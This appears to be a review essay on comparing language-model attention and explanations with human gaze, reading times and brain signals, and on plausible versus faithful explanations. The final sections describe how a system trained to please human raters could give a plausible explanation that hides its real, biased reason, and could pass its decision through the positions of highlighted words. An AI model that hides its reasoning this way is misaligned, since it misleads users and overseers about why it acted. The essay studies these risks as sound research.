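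An importance score could still be faithful even if it didn't come from an accurate model. Brandl and colleagues tested the scores' faithfulness by input reduction. They gave a BERT trained on the task only the highest-scoring word, then added the others in descending order of score, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. If the highest-scoring words are the ones BERT uses, the probability should rise early.

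Two small networks trained from scratch on the task did best in this test, although their agreement with gaze was only low to moderate. All the attention flows did worse, although they matched gaze better. Ranking words by rarity, which agrees with gaze about as well as some attention flows do, was worse than adding words at random. Human gaze did fairly well on relations, where only the two small networks gave a better order. The test is indirect, because a ranking from another network can pick out words that help BERT without describing how BERT works, and half-empty sentences are unlike BERT's normal input. But it gives no support to the idea that the score closest to gaze is the most faithful.

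### Programmers and source code

The clearest null result comes from programming. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 27 programmers reading and summarising short pieces of Java code. Six model set-ups, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, summarised the same 68 pieces. Attention weights and gradients are not available for closed models such as GPT-4, so the researchers used SHAP, which hides different combinations of words and measures how the output changes.

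Correlations between any one model and gaze measure were significant for at most 22% of the pieces of code. That is more than the roughly 5% expected by chance, but the significant correlations were both positive and negative, often near 0.5 or −0.5, and their averages were close to zero or negative. Correlations between models were significant far more often, for 85% of the pieces. Showing GPT-3.5 two summaries written by people made its summaries more human-like but did not bring its SHAP scores closer to gaze. Closer agreement with gaze was not associated with more accurate, complete, concise or readable summaries.

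Li and colleagues leave open whether SHAP is the wrong measure or the models process code differently from people. Earlier work found that attention in CodeGen, another code model, overlapped with programmers' gaze when the task was to answer questions about code. More recent projects train models to match programmers' gaze. *EyeMulator* (2025) fine-tunes code models on gaze data, and *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) trains a language model to predict where programmers will look.

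### Models that read from left to right

Most of the high correlations come from encoders such as BERT, which use the words both before and after each position. Current chatbots use decoders, which use only the words up to each position, so results for BERT may be weak evidence about decoders.

Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with a decoder, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on the same ZuCo sentences:

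| Score | BERT, ordinary reading | BERT, task | Llama, ordinary reading | Llama, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.40 | similar |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The score that worked best for BERT was useless for Llama. One reason is that early words in a decoder have more chances to receive attention. Suppose every position in a ten-word sentence spreads its attention evenly over itself and the words before it. The first word then receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, while the last receives only 1/10. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected the attention flow for this bias, but the correction may also have weakened the signal. They suggest that training matters too, since Llama learned to predict the next word while BERT learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides.

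Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the decoder architecture, because Llama is also more than 70 times the size of BERT. Wu and colleagues found that the large GPT-2, a decoder, was close to BERT large on both tasks. Saliency computed for a specific answer may suit decoders better than a general score for the whole sentence.

Larger decoders may even match some eye movements better. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied how often readers' eyes jumped from each word back to each earlier one. They predicted these jumps from a weighted sum of all the attention heads in a layer, and scored the prediction as a percentage of how well the average reader predicts an individual. For native speakers, the score rose from 35% with a large GPT-2 to 53% with the smallest LLaMA and 64% with the largest (65 billion parameters).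 Larger models have more heads in each layer, so the weighted sum has more terms to fit, but this probably explains only a few points of the rise. Training LLaMA to follow instructions, as developers do with chat models, lowered the score by about one point.

This is the opposite of the trend for surprisal, where larger models fit worse. But Gao and colleagues predicted where the eyes go back to, while the surprisal studies predicted how long they stay. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to test newer decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In two of three pairs, a version with further training on images and text predicted backward jumps modestly better than the text-only original. No study covered here has compared a current frontier model's attention weights with gaze, and outsiders generally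 have no access to those weights.

### What length and frequency produce alone

A score that gave higher values to long and rare words would correlate with gaze regardless of what else the model did. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's data, word length alone correlated with human fixation time at 0.75 within ZuCo sentences and 0.69 in GECO, more strongly than the saliency of any model they tested.

BERT has no direct measure of a word's length, but long words are mostly rare and often consist of several tokens. If a study adds up the scores of the tokens, a long word gets a high total even when every token has the same score. BERT's saliency correlated with word length at 0.72 in ZuCo and 0.65 in GECO. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement between human fixation time ($h$) and the model's score ($m$) would remain among words of the same length ($l$):

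$$r_{hm \cdot l} = \frac{r_{hm} - r_{hl}\,r_{ml}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hl}^2)(1 - r_{ml}^2)}}$$

For ZuCo, the correlation of 0.68 shrinks to about 0.30:

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.75 \times 0.72}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.72^2)}} \approx 0.30$$

Controlling for word length reduces the agreement on GECO from 0.54 to about 0.17. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over many sentences, but it suggests that word length accounts for more than half of the agreement. Controlling for word frequency as well would probably reduce it further.

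Word frequency alone correlates with gaze more strongly than some models' attention does. On the 48 sentences that people read both ordinarily and for the task, word frequency correlated with gaze at 0.58 in ordinary reading and 0.49 in the task. BERT's attention flow did better, but the correlations were lower for RoBERTa's (0.52 and 0.48) and T5's (0.48 and 0.45).

Some agreement survives better controls. Mouratidi and Poesio predicted eye movements from word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word was a function word, then tested whether adding a model score improved the prediction. Every BERT score did, as did Llama's raw attention and saliency. Zou and colleagues found that attention weights still correlated with reading times at about 0.3 after they removed the effects of word properties and screen position from those times. Also removing the effect of each word's relevance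 to the question lowered the correlation to about 0.2. Untrained networks with random weights had reached about 0.3 before any of these controls, so a correlation of that size with raw reading times is not evidence that a model has learned to read like a person.

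## What does a match with human reading prove about how a model works?

The same correlation between a model and human reading can arise in several ways. Suppose an attention head gives its largest weights to the words people look at longest. The model may rely on that head to predict the next word, or later layers may not use the head's output. The head may also just respond to rare words, which people read more slowly.

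Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations for a match with human reading by comparing the model with controls, such as an untrained copy, and by changing the model and measuring what happens.

### The untrained copy

A regression on a model's full vectors has one weight for each number in a vector. Larger models have longer vectors, so they give the regression more weights to fit, regardless of what the models have learned. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) measured how much this matters, using self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, eye movements from Dundee and Provo, and two sets of brain scans from people who read or heard English text.

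Across 25 trained models, the final-layer vectors of larger models (768 to 9,216 numbers per vector across all the models) predicted the human data better on three of the five datasets. Surprisal shows the opposite trend. Lin and colleagues then compared untrained and fully trained versions of the Pythia models. For example, if a trained model's predictions correlated with reading times at 0.12 and its untrained copy's at 0.09 (invented numbers), training would have contributed 0.03.

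Larger untrained models also did better than smaller ones, on four of the five datasets and at all four depths tested. Training contributed less as the models grew. This decline was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and the other six also showed a decline. On Provo and both sets of brain scans, the contribution of training fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues scored predictions on held-out data, so overfitting doesn't explain how untrained networks predict reading times. Even with random weights, a network gives each token its own vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Lin and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network transforms a sequence and only the final readout is trained. From the thousands of values the network produces, a regression can probably infer which words are long or rare.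 For the reading data, the baseline contained only the word's position in the sentence, so length and frequency may account for much of the untrained networks' success. A baseline that included them could change how much of the match is attributed to training.

Measures with a single number per word, such as the resolution depth of Riccio and Maturo, are less exposed to this problem.

Strict controls also remove many apparent matches with brain activity. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) used vectors from eight small models to predict brain recordings from people watching films or listening to a podcast. Only 67 of 432 results beat their toughest control, such as random vectors of the same size or vectors from shuffled text. Removing a particular kind of information from the vectors, such as surprisal, often made the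 predictions worse, but the effects were not specific enough to show that the brain and the model perform the same computation.

### A more human memory and a worse fit

Thamma and Heilbron (2025) made language models forget the exact wording of earlier text, as people do, and found that the models then predicted reading times less well (*Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*). This is evidence against treating a good fit to reading times as a sign of human-like processing.

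The models were small transformers with 14 million parameters, trained on 10 million words, about as much as a child hears in the first two to five years, and on 100 million words. The forgetful models multiplied each attention weight by a factor that shrank with distance, except that the most recent ten tokens, about seven words, kept their full weight to imitate brief human sensory memory. Each forgetful model had a counterpart without this decay that started from the same random weights and saw the training text in the same order.

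With the larger training set, forgetting lowered the models' average surprisal by 0.02 nats per token. It also raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on BLiMP, a test in which a model should give the grammatical sentence of each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. But surprisal from the same models predicted reading times less well on both Natural Stories and Dundee. The usual explanations for why a better language model predicts reading times worse don't apply easily. These models had learned from about as much text as a person encounters. When a model has memorised too much, regressions underestimate how long people spend on rare words, but the regressions here did not, although the fit suffered most on those words.

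Another way of making models forget, by contrast, improved their fit to reading times. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, used ALiBi, which penalises distant words at a different rate in each attention head. Thamma and Heilbron point out that ALiBi tends to act over much longer stretches of text than human working memory does. If they are right, the less human-like kind of forgetting gives the better fit. At the least, a change in fit is an unreliable sign of whether a model's mechanism has become more human.

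### Did temperature scaling help for the right reasons?

The fit can also improve a great deal while everything inside the model stays the same. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, divided a model's scores by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 changes the probabilities from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.507, 0.340 and 0.153. The order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. The idea was that readers might be less sure of what comes next than a language model's probabilities imply.

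Liu and colleagues tested different temperatures with four sizes of GPT-2 and three corpora. The best temperature was between 2.5 and 3.25, and it improved the fit to human reading by 14% to 89%, with the largest gains on Natural Stories. The larger models improved most, but the smaller ones still fitted better.

The paper's full title raises the question of whether the method works for the "right reasons". The scaled probabilities were poor forecasts of the text. On Dundee, scaling raised the average gap between the smallest GPT-2's confidence and its accuracy from 1.4 to 28.7 percentage points. Readers may be badly calibrated too, so this is not a serious objection. A bigger problem is that most of the gain came from words GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

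Suppose that the last token of a long surname has a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. That token adds 0.15 bits to the surprisal of the whole name. At a temperature of 2.5, its probability drops to 0.037 and it adds 4.8 bits, even though it is predictable. Temperature-scaled surprisal therefore partly reflects how many tokens a word is split into.

Liu and colleagues do not rule out that people really are bad at predicting rare words, which often consist of several tokens. Readers may also fixate such words more than once. They suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that includes every word in the reading corpora, to test whether the gain is an artefact of how it splits words. Until someone does this, we can infer little from an improvement of 89% about how closely GPT-2's uncertainty resembles a reader's.

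### Scoring attention heads against brain signals

These experiments show that a model's fit to human reading is a poor guide to how it works, but they don't test whether the model relies on its most human-like parts. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this directly in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026). They ranked attention heads by their similarity to human brain signals, removed the highest-ranked heads and measured how well the model could still do the same task.

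In the human version of the task, people saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth from four options (here B). The experimenters recruited 25 adults and recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity at the same time. The models were given words instead of icons, for example "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". Each question followed three solved examples with the same pattern. There were eight patterns.

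Each time a person's eyes landed on an icon, the researchers took the next 600 ms of signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head. This gave a fixation-related potential, a brain response timed from the start of a fixation. They averaged these responses for each pattern.

A voltage curve can't be compared directly with the numbers that an attention head produces. The researchers therefore measured how different the brain signals were for each pair of patterns, did the same for the head's outputs, and compared the two sets of differences. With three patterns and invented numbers, it might look like this:

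| Pair of patterns | Brain signals | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAABAAA and ABABCDC | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| AAABAAA and ABCDDCB | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ABABCDC and ABCDDCB | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The brain score is the rank correlation with the first column of numbers, so head X scores 1 and head Y scores −1. The real comparison used eight patterns, which make 28 pairs. A high score means that the head separates the patterns much as the brain signals do, but it doesn't show how either produces that separation.

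The patching score measures a head's causal importance. The researchers replaced some of the symbols in a prompt at random, which destroyed the pattern the model needed to work out the answer. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.13, the head's score on that prompt would be 0.03. For most models, they estimated the effect from gradients instead of making every replacement. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads.

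A concept score measured whether a head gave similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols.

### Removing the heads

Pinier and colleagues tested 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated across the heads of a model, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077. Brain scores and concept scores correlated at 0.10 on average, with a range from −0.20 to 0.33. This correlation was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

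The researchers then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after losing the same number of random heads. The table shows the largest extra loss, averaged over the 17 models. (The last two rankings use attention patterns that the researchers found among the most brain-like heads.)

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal (points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
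|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition-like attention | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty-like attention | at most 0.3 | |

The patching score had an advantage because it selects heads by their effect on the correct answer, so comparing brain-ranked removal with random removal is more informative. Over the first 30% of heads removed, the brain ranking did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so a head's resemblance to the brain signals is some evidence of its importance. But a researcher who used it to find the heads a model depends on would miss most of them.

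### Heads that look where people look

Two attention patterns were common among the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama 3.1 70B. Repetition heads attended to symbols that occur more than once, and novelty heads attended to symbols that occur only once, such as B in AAABAAA. The researchers found heads with similar patterns in the other models and compared their attention with how long people looked at each icon.

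After correction for average position preferences, the attention of the most novelty-like 1% of heads had an average correlation of 0.37 with human gaze, and the correlation was positive in all 17 models. For repetition heads, the average was −0.29, and the correlation was negative in all 17. Yet removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads over most of the range of heads removed. With all 5,120 heads, Llama 3.1 70B answered 71.5% of questions correctly. It answered 63.5% correctly after 800 novelty heads were removed, but typically less than 50% after 800 random heads were removed.

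The match with gaze has more than one possible explanation. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, so people may have looked at it because it stood out or because they had worked out that it was the answer. The correlation was 0.47 for those five patterns and 0.12 for the other three.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the novelty heads matter more than the main result implies. Heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others, and the random removals did not account for this. The researchers compared removing the 130 most repetition-like heads in Llama 3.1 70B with removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15. The main result may therefore depend partly on which layers the most novelty-like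 heads are in. Pinier and colleagues say that controls matched by layer would help.

### From symbol sequences to reading

The task had no sentences, grammar or story, and people could look back and forth among the icons as they liked. The brain ranking also used electrical signals, not fixation times. The novelty heads are the study's closest equivalent to gaze-like heads, but the researchers selected them by their attention pattern and compared them with gaze afterwards. We therefore can't conclude that heads chosen for their match with reading times would be equally unimportant to a model processing ordinary text.

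The human data are also limited. All the brain scores depend on the same 28 differences, calculated from one group average that gives more weight to people with more usable recordings. Noise in those differences would pull every correlation towards zero, so the true relation between brain resemblance and causal importance may be stronger than the measured 0.017.

Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate the head's importance. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a model's components rarely output zeros, so later layers receive input unlike anything they met in training. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's work. Hanna and colleagues consider it safer to replace a component's output with its output on another example. Removing heads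 can also understate their importance. If other heads do the same job, removing one set may have little effect even though the model normally uses it.

### What human-like heads might still reveal

A supporter of reading data could accept these results and still value human-like heads, because those heads may show how a model takes in a text even if they don't determine its answer. People also look at many things they don't use. Pinier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, writing that brain alignment captures how the model "reads the stimulus" and only faintly how it solves the task.

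On this view, a match with human reading could show which words a model registers as unusual, but not why it gave a certain answer. Even showing which words register as unusual requires evidence that the rest of the model uses what novelty heads pick up. The researchers looked for this evidence in Llama 3.1 70B with eight further tests, including finding a fact in a long text and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads in seven tests, and about the same in the eighth, which used ordinary prose. The researchers suggest that novelty-like attention could be a by-product. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it always attends to something, even when its output hardly matters.

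*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Merlin and Toneva further trained BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama so that people's brain scans became hard to predict from the models' vectors, while the models stayed equally good at predicting words. The scans came from people reading a Harry Potter chapter or transcripts of spoken stories. Control models were trained the same way but with the scans in shuffled order, and their match with the brain stayed intact.

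On more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. The evidence was weaker for GPT-2, where the difference just missed significance with the Harry Potter scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent across the other scans. Training models to predict the scans more accurately improved their test results.

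This shows that the information shared with the brain matters, but not that the model processes it in a human way. Scans of people reading reflect what the words mean and how they fit together, so training that removes everything predictive of the scans will probably remove some of that knowledge too. Shuffled scans can't control for this, because they no longer correspond to the text. A stricter control would remove a signal that is equally informative about the text but did not come from a brain.

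Researchers can also find important parts of a model without any human recordings. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on it by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units.

### A causal test on ordinary reading

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, have come closest to such a test. They asked why the fit to reading times peaks early in training. On three of four English corpora, the peak came at about the time when specialised attention heads suddenly appeared, some that copy repeated sequences and others that link grammatically related words. In the Pythia models this happened after about two billion tokens, but in the tiny GPT-2 models they trained themselves it could happen after only 64 million,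 so two billion is probably not a general limit.

They then switched off one head at a time and measured the fit again. Across five models, several checkpoints and four corpora, they found no significant relation between how specialised a head was and how removing it changed the fit, after correcting for the number of tests. Discouraging the grammatical heads throughout training had a clearer effect. It usually improved the final fit, although it made the models worse at grammar.

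Aoyama and Wilcox tested which heads affect the fit, whereas the argument for human reading signals also needs to know whether the model relies on the heads that fit best. An experiment could combine their reading data with the method of Pinier and colleagues:

1. On half the texts in a corpus, rank the heads by how much they improve the prediction of fixation times beyond length, frequency and surprisal. Discard any improvement that an untrained copy of the model also gives.
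2. On the other half, replace the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their outputs on unrelated sentences. Do the same with random heads from the same layers.
3. Compare how much each replacement harms next-word prediction and the model's answers to comprehension questions.

OneStop would suit this experiment because it has both eye movements and questions for every paragraph. If the top-ranked heads mattered no more than the random ones, a head's match with readers would be a poor guide to what the model relies on.

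If the heads that match human reading did matter more, replacing their outputs should also have the kind of effect that the reading measure suggests. For example, a group of heads might predict how long people need to get past "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell". If these heads help the model treat "raced" as the main verb, replacing their outputs should make "fell" less surprising in that sentence and leave its surprisal almost unchanged in "Last winter the barn fell". If surprisal changed by the same amount in both, the heads would be doing something more general, such as passing on that the previous word was "barn".

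## Should explanations of a model be judged by agreement with human readers?

The attention heads that match human gaze were a poor guide to what a model depends on. Comparing explanations with human readers might still make sense, because explanations are meant to inform people. Researchers can compare the words an explanation highlights with a rationale (the words a person marks as the reason for an answer) or with the words people look at longest.

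### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model did). An explanation can have one without the other, and agreement with human readers measures only plausibility.

Suppose that a classifier sorts film reviews into negative and positive, and that its training data contained many bad reviews of films by a director named Marlow. (The name and all the numbers are invented.) It starts from −1 and adds 3 points for "Marlow", 0.5 for "dull" and −0.5 for "brilliant". A standard function turns the total $t$ into the probability that the review is negative:

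$$P(\text{negative}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

For "A dull film from Marlow", the total is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. An explanation that highlights "Marlow" is faithful, because that word contributed most. But people would mark "dull" as the reason, so scoring explanations against their rationales would give full marks to one that highlights "dull" and none to the faithful one.

The two explanations lead users to expect different things of the next review:

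| Review | P(negative) | Classifier's answer | Expected from "dull" | Expected from "Marlow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant film from Marlow | 0.82 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| A dull film from Ortega | 0.38 | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Someone who believed the "dull" explanation would be wrong both times. The developer would also have no reason to suspect that the classifier treats a film's director as a negative signal.

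Comparing explanations with gaze instead of rationales might give a different result here. "Marlow" is a rare name, and people tend to look longer at rare words, so it could well have the longest reading time. The faithful explanation would then match the gaze data, but only by luck. If the classifier had relied on "dull" instead, the same data would favour the wrong explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human rationales doesn't solve this, because rationales record how people think the task should be done, while an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

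Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the more practical test of whether users make better decisions with the explanations than without. They imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

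### Can webcam gaze replace rationales?

Rationales are expensive to collect because annotators have to go back and mark words after solving the task. What they mark also depends on the guidelines they receive and on who they are. Gaze can be recorded during the task itself, and a webcam is much cheaper than a laboratory eye tracker. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether webcam recordings could be used in place of rationales.

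The study used recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Each participant saw a question, searched a paragraph for the answer and pressed the space bar when they found it. The rationale was the answer that crowd workers had marked, typically two or three words in a paragraph of 80 to 100 words.

Brandl and colleagues first asked how well gaze picks out the rationale. They used AUROC, the score that EyeBench uses for comprehension, to measure how often a word from the rationale received more reading time than a word from the rest of the text. Suppose two answer words received 30% and 15% of the reading time and three other words received 25%, 20% and 10%. The answer word has the higher share in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. In the real data, the averages ranged from 59% to 73%, with chance at 50%. German readers had the highest scores,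 at around 70%, but they were the smallest group. Gaze contains some information about where the answer is, but too little to be a good way of locating it.

The next step was to compare explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues trained four multilingual models to answer the questions: multilingual BERT, a lighter version of it, and two sizes of XLM-R, a related model. They then scored every word with five methods:

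- first-layer attention
- last-layer attention
- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score of the model's answer and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs

LRP identified the rationale far better than gaze did, with AUROC scores from about 67% to 96%. The attention-based methods mostly scored below 65%.

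For gaze to replace rationales, it should rank the five explanation methods in the same order as rationales do. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales but is useful where collecting them isn't feasible.

This result is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.52 between two rankings of only five methods would not be significant, so the calculation must have used more than five pairs of ranks. It may have counted the three training runs separately, although they are not independent evidence.

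Comparing methods with human rationales generally favoured the gradient-based ones (Gradient × Input and LRP), which earlier work had found to be more faithful. First-layer attention tended to rank higher when methods were compared with gaze instead. A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with gaze would therefore be more likely to choose a less faithful one. Similarly, in the 2022 study of BERT and gaze, the scores closest to gaze were not the ones that best identified the words BERT's predictions depended on.

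The test was also easy. The rationale was the answer, so an explanation that highlighted it mostly repeated the model's output. And Brandl and colleagues left out texts on which the model's answer overlapped too little with the correct one. Plausible and faithful explanations are most likely to differ on those texts, because a model that answers wrongly has often relied on words that a person would ignore.

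### What the webcams measured

Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) made the recordings for *WebQAmGaze*. They recruited 600 people and kept 353 after removing those with too many wrong answers, slow webcams or technical faults. The eye-tracking software's average error was roughly 75 to 140 pixels, depending on the screen. On the same screens, words were 40 pixels high and between 48 pixels ("in") and 150 pixels ("competitive") wide. An error of average size can therefore move a recorded fixation to a neighbouring word or another line.

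Averaging over many readers removes some of the noise in webcam recordings. Nine of the texts also appear in MECO, which used laboratory eye trackers. Relative fixation times from the webcam and laboratory recordings correlated at 0.35 to 0.76. The correlation was highest for a text with 117 webcam readers and lowest for a text with four.

Glasses seem to make webcam eye tracking less accurate, so better webcams or lighting would not solve everything. Brandl and colleagues also recorded ten people on the same laptop in the same room. For the six without glasses, an average of 54% of gaze samples landed near the point they were asked to look at, compared with 20% for the four with glasses. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that discarding poor recordings would also exclude many people who wear glasses.

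A more basic problem is that, in all three languages, people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly. The correlation between reading time and accuracy ranged from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. Ribeiro and colleagues report that searches took 23.2 seconds on average when they ended in a right answer and 28.9 seconds when they ended in a wrong one. When people read without knowing the question, right answers followed slightly longer reading (40.9 seconds against 37.6), although this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

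People may look at a text for a long time because they can't find the answer in it. The abstract of *WebQAmGaze* says that longer fixation on the relevant words indicates a correct answer, but the share of reading time that people spent on those words did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. When Brandl and colleagues removed wrong answers and poor recordings, gaze identified the rationale only marginally better.

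### Why agreement with people might still matter

Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but people can't use it to work out what the model will do. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible, and can't use it unless they can make sense of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret an explanation.

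Sometimes a user needs only a plausible explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the value of 5! (5 factorial). The model may have memorised the answer, but saying so would teach the student nothing. The student needs to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. This explains the arithmetic rather than the model, so it is reasonable to judge it as a lesson.

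Problems arise when users mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports interviews with AI experts about systems that explain a classifier's decision in words. One expert noted that such a system can add information that is correct but played no part in the classifier's decision. Another warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine.

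Doctors may also judge plausibility to catch a model's errors. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) lists this among its clinical requirements, along with faithfulness. If a faithful explanation shows that a diagnosis depends on an irrelevant part of a scan, the doctor has reason to distrust it. The highlight on "Marlow" is similarly useful because it looks wrong, which exposes the classifier's flaw. A developer who selected explanations for agreement with people would remove these warnings.

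### Do convincing explanations help people predict a model?

A supporter of the human standard could reply that people understand familiar explanations better, and so can better predict what the model will do next. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. The table of film reviews is an example of counterfactual simulation.

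The study measured how accurately people predicted a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations, because some outputs are easy to guess without them. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation, which is predicting the model's output on an altered input. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

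Chen and colleagues found the same for explanations that language models give for their own answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions and collected an explanation for each answer. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered that it isn't.

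Chen and colleagues generated many such follow-up questions and had people infer the model's answers from the explanation. They define an explanation's precision as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{follow-up questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's}}{\text{follow-up questions that the explanation allows people to answer}}$$

On the two film reviews, the "dull" explanation has a precision of 0 and the "Marlow" explanation has a precision of 1. For the GPT models, precision was about 80%, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues infer that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more informative. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current models. Still, the difference between approval and predictive value is a reason to measure both.

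Faithful explanations don't automatically help either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how the model's predictions and the explanations changed. They did only slightly better than guessing on new texts, and the explanations made no difference. This held even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word, as the film classifier does.

These studies are indirect evidence about gaze, because people can like an explanation that doesn't match where they look. A more direct test would compare how well people predict the model's behavior from two equally faithful sets of highlights, one closer to human gaze than the other. If the gaze-like highlights led to better predictions, developers would have a reason to prefer them among faithful explanations.

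### Rewarding persuasion

A developer who measures agreement with people might also train a system to increase it. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg explain how this could go wrong. They consider systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor gives an answer based only on those words. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else.

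Their example is an invented review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "disappointed" only by how short it was. Suppose the system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. People avoid giving a country's name as their reason, and the developer has trained the selector to imitate human rationales. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies the review as negative. The resulting explanation agrees with human rationales but hides the real reason for the classification.

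Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of hidden communication in real systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it guessed one system's decisions correctly 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. On news articles with four possible topics, it guessed another system's decisions correctly 42% of the time, where chance was 25%. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. But nothing in the usual training prevents it, and a user who reads the highlighted words would never notice.

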